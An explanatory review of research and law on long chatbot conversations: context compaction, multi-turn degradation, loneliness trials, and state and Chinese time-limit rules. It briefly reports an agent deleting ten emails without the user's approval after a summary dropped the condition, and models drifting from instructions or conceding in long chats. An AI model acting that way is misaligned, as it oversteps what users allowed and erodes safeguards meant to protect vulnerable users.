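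When compaction deletes important text, the loss is sudden. *Governance Decay* (2026), which studies agents that use tools, distinguishes this from fading attention, where the text is still present and a model could in principle act on it. A model can't recover deleted text by paying closer attention.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) measures how often this happens to instructions that a user gives once and expects the model to keep following. In one example, a summary dropped the user's condition and described the job only as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user said to continue, the agent deleted ten emails without approval. Summaries kept at most 28.6% of a set of real instructions from coding conversations.

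It's unclear whether a mention of suicide would disappear as often as a preference about how to edit code. A summariser might treat it as far more important, especially if the developer has told it to look for such things, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries. But very long conversations are hard to summarise well. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), a model asked to compress 96,000 tokens attends poorly to the whole history and produces short, inconsistent summaries.

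Tokens seem the obvious unit because they determine when compaction happens. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming tool, compacts at a set percentage of the context window. That percentage is configurable, so the number of tokens at which an early message disappears depends on the settings as well as the model.

A count of the tokens in the current context drops after each compaction, so a safeguard set to start at a high count would switch off just when compaction may have removed a warning. A better unit is the number of compactions, which the product can count exactly because it carries out each one itself. OpenAI's programming tool Codex already warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate", though this warning is about accuracy, not safety.

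### Many turns or many tokens?

Turns and tokens usually increase together, but an experimenter can separate them to some extent. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 task instructions into pieces. One was a maths problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight and gives the numbers in later messages.

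Fifteen models received the pieces of an instruction either as a list in one message or one at a time over several turns. They kept 95.1% of their performance on the original instruction when given the list, but performance fell by 39% on average when the pieces came over several turns. The best results fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled.

The longer conversations contained more tokens because they included the model's replies, but token count is unlikely to explain the drop, which appeared in conversations of only two turns. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, most of the loss of reliability came from splitting an instruction at all, and using more pieces, up to eight, made little further difference. A clock that adds one for every turn doesn't fit this pattern, because it would count the eighth turn as four times as risky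 as the second.

Laban and colleagues found that the models often answered before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers. In one variation, the user repeated every piece of information in a final message. This raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the earlier conversation still kept the score below the 90.9 that the model achieved when given the same list alone.

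*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the models misunderstand what the user wants, and that they don't lose ability over several turns. That would also be a problem with the content of the exchange, so it doesn't support token count as the cause.

*Is Length Really A Liability?* tested three small models on a final factual question, varying both the number of turns before it and their content, which was procedural chatter, related topics, vague questions or misleading ones. Accuracy mostly held steady or improved as the lead-in got longer. It fell with length only for Qwen2.5, when the added turns were misleading questions that pushed it towards a wrong answer. In that case, the model also became less likely to say it didn't know.

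A similar experiment on safety would keep the total number of tokens fixed while changing the number of turns, and then do the reverse. *MT-PingEval* (2026) fixes the token budget in this way, but for games in which two models cooperate. The nearest safety test, by Hadeliya and colleagues, added filler without more user exchanges. No comparable result shows how extra turns affect safety when the number of tokens stays constant.

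### How well does a token count stand in for the rest?

| Proposed cause | Evidence | Best unit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions receive a smaller share of attention | Models do drift from written instructions, but attention falls between turns, and equal amounts of text have unequal effects | Tokens or turns, as a rough guide |
| The model builds on its own earlier replies | Good for ordinary tasks, where replacing the replies helps even if length stays the same; indirect for safety | Number of concessions |
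| Emotional or philosophical talk moves the model out of character | Good in three open-weight models with simulated users; the drift can reverse | Kind of content |
| Safety training used mostly short examples | Plausible, with no direct test | None of its own; depends on the training data |
| Truncation or compaction removes warnings | Good for users' instructions to agents; unknown for personal disclosures | Number of compactions |

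Each of these causes except short training examples has more chances to take effect as a conversation gets longer. Token count would therefore probably correlate somewhat with unsafe replies across millions of chats, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular chat has become risky.

A token threshold can trigger a safeguard too early or too late. A user who pastes in a long report and asks for a summary may reach 50,000 tokens in the first message, before the model has conceded anything or drifted. Fifteen short messages about grief and their replies might total only 5,000 tokens, but by that point the models in the Assistant Axis experiment had already moved out of their usual range. Lowering the threshold to catch the second conversation would trigger the safeguard in many harmless ones.

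A cumulative token count includes the tokens that compaction removes, so it at least wouldn't fall when a warning disappears from the context. It still wouldn't measure what the model has conceded or what the user is talking about. A turn count is better in that a pasted report doesn't inflate it, but it would be the same for fifteen turns of debugging as for fifteen turns about suicide.

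## Does harm to users grow with the time they spend?

Several studies have found that people who use chatbots more are lonelier or more attached to the chatbots. The differences are small, and some probably arise because lonely people turn to chatbots more. Trials that control how people use AI suggest that attachment can grow over weeks of short daily chats, and that two weeks without AI makes people slightly less lonely. None of these studies shows that harm starts after one, two or three hours of use in a day.

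### Four weeks of daily chats

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked adults in the United States to chat for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of conversation. Some could talk about anything, while others received a daily prompt that was either personal (such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for) or non-personal (such as discussing how historical events shaped modern technology). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

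Participants regularly filled in questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use that causes trouble in daily life). Emotional dependence is narrower than emotional reliance because its questions cover craving the chatbot and feeling distressed without it, but not neglected relationships and obligations.

People who chatted for longer each day scored worse on all four measures, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores, age, gender and the assigned conditions. The researchers fitted two statistical models, one that predicts the score in the final week and one that uses the scores from every survey.

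| Outcome | Scale | Average at first measurement | Difference with longer daily use, final week | Difference with longer daily use, all surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | 1.45 | +0.11 | +0.03 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | 1.20 | +0.04 | +0.02 |

The differences are in points on each scale, and "longer" means one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) more chat per day. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes. The margins of error in the paper's comparison of the three modes imply a standard deviation between two and a half and six minutes, depending on whether the comparison counted each participant once or once per survey. The table therefore compares people whose daily chat time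 differed by a few minutes.

A difference of 0.03 points in loneliness is tiny. The questionnaire has eight questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 4, so it is as if one in four of the participants who chatted longer had moved a single answer up by one step. The difference is about 4% of the standard deviation in loneliness at the start of the study. The final-week difference in emotional dependence is larger, equivalent to about one person in nine scoring a full point higher.

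That larger figure is also less reliable. The final-week model is listed as covering 981 people but has 4,896 degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how many separate observations a calculation uses. This is what the model would have if each person's five surveys were treated as coming from five different people, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The all-surveys model accounts for repeated scores from the same person. Its associations with time are still statistically significant, but the one for emotional dependence is about two-thirds smaller than in the final-week model.

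### What the trial did not randomise

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the mode and the kind of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat beyond the five-minute minimum. The trial's results on time are therefore correlations.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week, or 0.08 over the four weeks, which is more than the difference associated with longer daily use. Socialising fell at a similar rate. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, so we can't tell from the trial whether people would have been better or worse off without ChatGPT.

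The random assignment allows a rough check on whether extra minutes cause dependence. People with the engaging voice chatted for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, and text users for 4.35. If more minutes led to more dependence and nothing else differed, the engaging-voice group should have become more dependent. But in the final-week model, they scored 0.11 points lower on dependence than text users who chatted for the same length of time, and their longer chats would offset only part of that difference. Voice differs from text in more than duration, so this doesn't rule out an effect of time, but it suggests that how people use a chatbot can matter at least as much as a few extra minutes.

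Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report on the same trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, so their paper isn't independent confirmation. They also analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional content and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. The trial may have included very few users like that. Its 981 participants mostly chatted for about five minutes a day, and Fang and colleagues, who monitored usage throughout, saw no extreme use.

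### Do lonely people simply chat more?

Someone whose partner moves out may feel lonely and start talking to a chatbot in the evenings. A survey would then show more loneliness alongside more chatbot use, even if the chatbot had no effect or helped a little. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. A third event, such as the breakup, can also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

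Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, accounts for differences that existed on the first day but not for later events, such as a breakup in the second week.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They tested whether social chatbot use predicted loneliness and whether loneliness predicted chatbot use. An increase in use predicted an increase in loneliness when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection, though people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

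The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that chatbot use makes people lonelier rests on one question. The broader measure is also more stable, so it might miss a short-lived change that the single question picks up. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that the researchers also tracked major life events such as breakups and moves, which partly addresses the problem. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

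Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters and other personas. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey. Those who had used the chatbots intensively at first tended to still do so, and intensive users at the second survey had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people in person.

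But the second survey measured later use, time with people and later wellbeing all at once, so it can't show which came first. Someone who had become unhappy might have then withdrawn from friends and used Character.AI more. Use at the first survey came before later wellbeing, but had no significant direct association with it (β = −0.03, p = 0.51) once the model included later use and earlier wellbeing. The researchers found a small indirect association, in which early use predicted continued use and continued use went with lower wellbeing, but continued use and later wellbeing were measured at the same time, so their order is also unknown.

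"Intensity" in this study describes how far chatbot use had become part of a person's everyday life, not how many minutes they spent on it. This may be more relevant to emotional reliance, but a product can't measure it with a timer.

### Trials that control the amount of use

To find out whether chatbot use causes harm, researchers have to decide who uses a chatbot and for how long. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Chatting with Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

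This result is evidence against a large effect of three weeks of short daily chats. But a trial with 183 people could easily miss a difference as small as the ones Fang and colleagues found. The trial also doesn't test whether longer chats are worse, because both groups had the same daily minimum.

Responses may still have varied between participants. People who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a larger impact on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano counted helpful and harmful impacts together in that analysis, so a larger impact doesn't mean more harm. Replika also doesn't seem to have been especially hard to give up. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that in a follow-up four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

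The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, took part in a much larger study of repeated use, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). "Dose" means how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing emotions or claiming to have lived experiences. The researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. "Exposure" refers to use over time. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to chat for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 adults had a single session and returned for a survey about a month later.

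Each week, participants in the main trial rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. This "separation distress", a sign of attachment, rose by about 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, and faster with the warmer versions, while participants' sense that the chatbot understood them fell by about 1.7 points a week.

The rise came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may reflect the end of the study rather than four weeks of accumulated use. Participants' behaviour at the end gives some support to accumulated use as an explanation. About 44% chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, although this took extra time, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the month or the single session, so other differences between the two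 groups could have contributed.

The conversations were far too short for any of these effects to depend on a long context. Each lasted 5 to 10 minutes, so 20 of them took 100 to 200 minutes over the month. Half of the participants also had a chatbot with no memory of earlier chats, and memory made little difference to most of the results. A model degradation clock would have reset every day while the person's attachment grew.

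Growing attachment did not clearly harm people's wellbeing. The warm and cold versions had the same effect on emotional health, and their effects on social health did not differ significantly. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people who had a single session, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional chats may have been more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

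### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took AI away from 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned one group to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of common AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT a message from any device.

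Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.03). This group also reported more social support and more in-person contact. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The break had no significant effect on mood or broader measures of psychological wellbeing.

This is better evidence that ordinary AI use can cause loneliness than any of the surveys, because participants could not choose their group based on how lonely they were. But they knew whether they had given up AI, and the study included only people willing to do so for $40 a week. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the people who left were doing unusually well or badly, the comparison could be misleading. Adjusting for dropout gave similar estimates, but such adjustments can only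 use what the researchers know about the people who left.

Few participants used ChatGPT for company. About 84% said they used it most for productivity, and only 3.2% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some people in the two-week group wrote that they had asked others for help they would normally have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes.

If this is how the effect works, minutes are a poor measure of it. Asking ChatGPT for a recipe takes a minute, but it may replace a half-hour phone call with a parent. Spending three hours formatting a spreadsheet with ChatGPT may not replace any human contact.

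Zhao and colleagues also looked at whether heavier users benefited more from the break. The effect on loneliness did not vary with the daily use participants had reported (β = 0.002, p = 0.97), but it was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer (β = −0.11, p = 0.02), possibly because AI becomes part of more daily routines over months or years.

Neither result is conclusive. People often misjudge how long they use an app, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.09 for the daily-time result, so the true difference could be almost as large as the average effect of the whole break. The account-age result is a correlation within the trial, because the researchers could not randomly assign when people joined ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

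### Benefits, and who gets them

Chatbots can also relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports experiments in which companion apps did so, and the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the effect as about equal to that of interacting with a person. A safeguard that cut everyone's time with chatbots would take away some of this relief.

The relief may fade with repeated use. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer chatbots improved people's mood during a conversation by about 2.5 points more than colder ones on a 100-point scale, but the improvement shrank over the month. The warmer chatbots were also 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Measuring people after only one conversation would have overstated how well the warmer chatbots did after a month.

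The same person can also experience both benefits and harms. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which companions could improve users' mental health but might harm their relationships with other people. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (HIIT, 2026), a news item from a Finnish research institute, describes a similar pattern in a study that drew partly on social media. The study's quasi-experiments compared similar groups without random assignment, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the trials.

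Evidence on lonely users, who might seem the obvious people to protect, conflicts:

- A large study of Japanese adults, cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, found that companion use went with higher wellbeing, most strongly among very lonely people.
- Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among users with few social contacts who seek emotional support from AI companions.

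Both findings are associations, and the two groups differ because having few friends is not the same as feeling lonely. People may also have wanted different kinds of support. There is currently no good basis for assuming that an extra hour of use harms or helps every lonely user.

Previous use of companion chatbots may be a better warning sign than time spent. In exploratory analyses, Fang and colleagues found that people who had already used companion chatbots were more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT at the end of the trial (β = 0.12) and had slightly more problematic use. This association was larger than the one with daily minutes in the all-surveys model. Habits may carry over from one chatbot to another, or people prone to dependence may seek out companion chatbots. In either case, a clock that starts when someone opens a new account would not account for their earlier use.

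A chatbot's design and the topic of conversation can change the risk even when the time spent stays the same. Kirk and colleagues found that about 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more as the weeks passed but liked it less, which they treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who chatted with a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would develop this pattern. When the warm version also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one in 11. All participants had the same schedule of short weekday chats, so a user exposure clock would show the same exposure for all of them.

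Time spent and kind of use are also hard to separate outside an experiment. In a survey before their main trial, Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users had 11 times the odds of having sought companionship or emotional support from AI. Warning a product's heaviest users would reach many people who use it this way, but it would also interrupt programmers and students who spend long hours on work.

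### Which unit of time fits the evidence?

A user exposure clock could count minutes in one sitting, minutes in a day, days of use or months since a person started using the chatbot. These measures can rank the same users quite differently. Someone who chats for four hours on one Saturday a month has a long session but few days of use, while someone who chats for ten minutes every night has short sessions but many days of use.

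| Unit | Evidence on harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes in one sitting | None of these studies tested it separately | Daily totals combine one long chat and several short ones |
| Minutes a day | Fang and colleagues found small associations with all four outcomes; Zhao and colleagues found no clear link with the effect of a break | People chose their own daily time |
| Days or weeks of repeated use | Kirk and colleagues found growing separation distress; Zhao and colleagues found less loneliness after two weeks without AI | The end of the study may explain some of the distress; two weeks off doesn't show how many days of use cause harm |
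| Months or years | Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect of the break in people with older accounts; Folk and Dunn found mixed results over a year | People who start earlier or keep going may differ from others |

The evidence of harm is somewhat stronger for repeated use over weeks than for long hours in a single day. It comes from two large trials, in one of which attachment grew among people who chatted for no more than 10 minutes a day. A clock that counts the days a person used the chatbot over the past month would record this repeated use, while one that resets each night would not.

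Counting days of use doesn't distinguish someone who asks for a recipe every evening from someone who tells the chatbot about their marriage every evening. The studies don't show that daily use is harmful in itself, and most daily users may be fine. A long run of daily use might be a reason to look more closely at what the person is using the chatbot for, but it is a weak reason to interrupt them.

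Total hours over weeks or months might work better than either measure, since it combines frequency and duration. None of these trials varied it independently. A trial could separate total time from frequency by assigning some people to one 70-minute chat a week and others to ten minutes a day, with the same topics and the same chatbot. If the daily group became more attached, frequency would matter in addition to total time.

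### Is there a threshold at one, two or three hours?

If harm began at a particular number of hours, the data would show little change up to that point and a steeper rise after it. Fang and colleagues could not have found such a threshold at an hour or more a day, because their heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. They also fitted straight lines, which assume that each extra minute adds the same amount of harm. Extending those lines to two or three hours would be guesswork.

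The assigned chats in the other trials were also short. A participant in Kirk and colleagues' main trial spent about three hours with the chatbot over a whole month, which a three-hour daily limit would allow in one day. Zhao and colleagues required at least 15 minutes of daily use, so their sample may include people who used ChatGPT for hours a day. But they tested whether the effect of the break changed steadily with daily use, and that test would not reveal a sudden change after a certain number of hours.

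The only hint about smaller amounts of use comes from Folk and Dunn's survey, where even small increases in chatbot use made a difference to loneliness, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. That result depends on the same single question, and the same doubts about cause apply. If it is right, a safeguard that starts after three hours would miss much of the effect.

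A limit of two or three hours may still be reasonable because it would pick out unusually heavy users, some of whom may be losing sleep or missing work. These trials barely include such users. The exact number is a judgement, and these studies give no reason to prefer two hours to three.

This is also true of limits for minors. The trials by Fang and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues, and Guingrich and Graziano all involved adults, as did the surveys by Zhang and colleagues and by Folk and Dunn. Zhang and colleagues cite a US survey in which about three-quarters of teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. A 14-year-old who chats for an extra hour at night may lose sleep before school, or contact with friends at an age when friendships are still forming. Measurements of adults who chat for five minutes a day can't show how much harm that does.

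## What do current laws and products count?

Laws that require a safeguard after long use of a chatbot set the threshold in hours. New York and California already require notices after three hours, China requires one after two, and from July 2027 California will by default limit children to one hour at a time. None of these rules sets a number of tokens, turns or messages. Companies have used both model degradation clocks and user exposure clocks. Microsoft once capped the number of turns in a Bing chat because the model became less reliable in long chats, while ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions.

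The American laws apply to "companion" chatbots, a broader category than the name suggests. California's definition covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions, with some exceptions. It can include ChatGPT and Gemini as well as apps such as Replika, according to *SB 1119* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes Oregon's definition as narrower because it depends on how a chatbot behaves and exempts more products.

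### Three hours of "continuing" interaction

New York has the simplest rule. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), the operator of an AI companion must tell users, verbally or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the beginning of an interaction, though this opening notice is required at most once a day. During "continuing AI companion interactions", the operator must repeat the notice at least every three hours. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives the effective date as 5 November 2025. The law covers adults as well as minors, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. It requires only this notice, so an operator can comply without suggesting a break.

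The law has no rule for when one interaction ends and another begins, a gap that Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* also notes. In the earlier example, a user has six 50-minute chats in a day. If each chat is a separate interaction, New York requires one notice that day, at the start. If the six chats are one continuing interaction, a second notice is due after three hours. It's also unclear whether the time between chats counts towards the three hours, and whether switching to another character starts a new interaction.

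California's SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Newsom approved it on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). The law requires a notice at least every three hours during "continuing companion chatbot interactions", but only for users the operator knows are minors. It must remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Operators must tell adults that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human, and the law sets no interval for repeating that notice.

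SB 243 leaves "continuing" just as vague. A 15-year-old who has the six 50-minute chats would get one break reminder if the chats count as one interaction and none if they don't. A 15-year-old who has given a false date of birth might get none however long the chat lasts, because the duty depends on the operator knowing that the user is a minor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* calls this knowledge standard the narrowest of the three western states' standards. Oregon's duties also apply when an operator "has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, and Washington's cover chatbots directed at minors as well as known minors.

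### Hourly notices for minors

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators to give all users a notice that the chatbot is AI, both at the beginning of "the interaction" and at least every three hours "during continued interaction". If the operator knows the user is a minor, or the chatbot is directed at minors, the operator must give the notice at least every hour "during continuous interaction". The law doesn't require break reminders, but operators must take reasonable measures to ensure their chatbots don't discourage minors from taking breaks.

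The law defines neither "continued" nor "continuous". In ordinary English, a chat that someone resumes after dinner could be continued without being continuous. On that reading, a pause would restart the count for minors but not for adults, which legislators seem unlikely to have intended. They probably meant the same thing by both words, but operators can't be sure.

Washington has no once-a-day exception, so splitting the same use into more chats can produce more notices. An adult who has six 50-minute chats would get six notices if each chat is a separate interaction and two if they are all one. An earlier version of the bill, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, required a notice at the beginning of the interaction and, listed separately, at the start of a new session. The final law leaves out the line about sessions, so an operator could argue that a new session doesn't begin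 a new interaction, and give the adult two notices instead of six.

By June 2026, eleven states had passed chatbot laws, according to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) divides them into three groups by how often operators must remind users that they are talking to AI:

- Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for all users.
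- California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require one every three hours for minors only.
- Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

Oregon's notice, like California's, also includes a prompt to take a break. After three hours, a child in Oregon could therefore get a break reminder, while a child in Washington would have had several notices that the chatbot is not human but no suggestion to stop.

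IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a federal bill with a similar rule, the Safeguarding Adolescents from Exploitative Bots Act, which would require breaks after three hours of "uninterrupted use". The bill was part of a package that had passed a House committee. The word "uninterrupted" suggests that a pause would restart the count, but the rule would still need to set a minimum pause. Otherwise someone could reset the count by putting the phone down for a minute.

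### California's time limits for children

Adam's Law, or SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine and restricts use instead of only requiring notices. Both GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the final text, and CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) record that it became law on 10 September 2026. The part with the time limits becomes operative on 1 July 2027. From then on, a company that lets under-18s use a companion chatbot must apply these default settings:

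- persistent memory is off, with some flexibility for users aged 16 and 17;
- push notifications are off;
- a child can spend at most one hour in a "single continuous usage session";
- a child can spend at most two hours a day chatting with all the companion chatbots that the company controls.

Only a parent can change the defaults. If the child's account has no linked parent account, the limits stay in place. Penalties can reach $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue.

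The law does not define a "single continuous usage session" or say how long a break must last before a new one begins. This matters less than the similar gap in the notice laws because this law also has a daily limit. In the example of six 50-minute chats, a child would reach the daily limit 20 minutes into the third chat, however the company defines a session. If there were no breaks between chats, the child would reach the one-hour session limit 10 minutes into the second.

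In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's one-hour limit as applying to "a single conversation". Under that wording, a child could arguably have reset the count by opening a new chat. The final wording fits a user exposure clock better because a session can include several conversations.

The daily limit applies to a child's combined time on one company's chatbots, so a child could spend two hours on one company's app and then two more on another's. Time counts toward the limit whatever the child is doing. If a general-purpose chatbot qualifies as a companion, 90 minutes of help with a history essay would leave 30 minutes for anything else that day. The time limits have no exception for a child who is in the middle of asking for help.

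These limits may also apply to adults. A company must either determine users' ages by the methods set out in California law or give everyone the protections meant for children. If it chooses the second option, it can't change a user's default settings unless it actually knows that the user is not a child.

SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's three-hour reminder for minors. TechNet, an industry group, had raised concerns about overlap between the two laws, which may be one reason for the repeal. The new law instead requires "usage reminders" and an AI-status notice repeated periodically during "extended interactions", but it sets no interval for either. The repeal has no start date of its own. According to GovBuddy, most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after they are signed. If that applies here, SB 243 will stop requiring the three-hour reminder on 1 January 2027, six months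 before the time limits begin.

### A clause about weakening safeguards

SB 1119 has one provision that directly addresses the weakening of safety behaviour, but it covers only 16- and 17-year-olds and sets no numerical limit. A company may give these users persistent memory by default only if it has effective guardrails against "the risk of degradation of the operator's child safety measures". These could be controls that stop memory from bringing back or extending earlier exchanges on high-risk topics, or "research-backed technical controls, including limits on multiturn conversations".

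A limit on turns is only one of the provision's options, so a company could comply without counting turns by blocking certain topics from memory. The provision requires nothing of a company that leaves memory off.

Turning memory off also doesn't prevent a conversation from becoming very long. For users aged 16 and over, the law allows a company to store past conversations for the user to continue later, provided it doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. A 17-year-old could return to the same conversation for 45 minutes every evening for a month without breaking either time limit. The daily count would reset each day while the conversation kept growing.

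Other parts of the law could address the problem indirectly. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable measures against those it finds. If it finds in testing that the model handles suicidal messages worse after 300 turns, it must act on that risk. But the law doesn't require tests at any particular conversation length, so a company that tests only short conversations may never find the problem.

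California also requires companies to have a protocol for preventing companion chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content, for adults as well as minors. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. This duty depends on what the user writes, so neither clock is involved. However, the provision doesn't require companies to check that the protocol still works late in a conversation.

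### China's two-hour reminder

China's rules on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as care or companionship. The rules exclude work assistants, customer service and educational tools if these don't involve such interaction. An evening spent working on an essay with a study tool could therefore count towards California's limits but not China's.

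*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, shows that the final text kept the draft's two-hour reminder. Each time a user's continuous use passes two hours, the provider must remind them, in the chat or in a pop-up, to pay attention to how long they have used the service. The rule covers users of all ages. It doesn't define "continuous", so the six 50-minute chats could produce two reminders, after two and four hours of use, or none.

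The final version may be a little milder than the draft. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the December 2025 draft required providers to ask users to take a break after two hours. A provider can now comply by telling users how long they have been chatting, without suggesting a break.

The same article also requires a provider to remind a user prominently that the content comes from AI when it finds that the user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. This requirement depends on the user's condition, not on hours of use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists both this notice and the two-hour reminder as duties towards users who show such signs, but in the full translation the two-hour reminder is a separate sentence without that condition. If Latham & Watkins' reading were right, most users would never see the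 two-hour reminder.

Providers must also offer a mode for minors, with settings that include periodic reminders of reality and time limits. The rules don't specify how often the reminders must appear or how long the time limits should be. They ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, regardless of how long they use the service.

Chinese regulators were concerned with overuse. According to Latham & Watkins, they identified emotional dependency and psychological harm among the risks of companion apps. Providers may not make it a goal to replace users' social contact or encourage addiction. A reminder about time fits that concern with overuse. New York's notice corrects users who may think they are talking to a human, but users who know they are talking to a machine may still spend too long with it.

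### Why one, two or three hours?

The texts of SB 1119, Washington's law and China's rules give no reason for their numbers. Washington's law comes closest, with findings on "prolonged, personalized, and emotionally adaptive conversations" and a greater risk of emotional dependency among minors. These findings explain why legislators wanted more frequent notices for minors, but not why they chose one hour instead of 30 minutes or two hours.

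In its analysis of SB 1119, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the bill's default one-hour and two-hour limits without explaining them. The committee argues for protecting children from chatbots in general. It describes deaths that families blame on chatbots and cites a Minnesota report in which about half of teenagers had used companion chatbots and 11% used them daily. This evidence gives reasons to act but doesn't support a particular time limit.

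A California Legislature analysis of SB 243 puts average use of Character.AI at around two hours a day, though it doesn't compare that figure with the thresholds. If the figure is right, the average user would not reach SB 243's three-hour mark even by doing all of a day's chatting in one sitting, but a child with average use would reach SB 1119's daily limit.

The three-hour interval may have become common because states copied one another. The Future of Privacy Forum describes Oregon's and Washington's laws as building on California's. A shared interval makes it easier for companies to comply in several states, but the fact that several states use it isn't evidence that it is the right one. The trials of chatbot use and wellbeing don't provide a threshold either.

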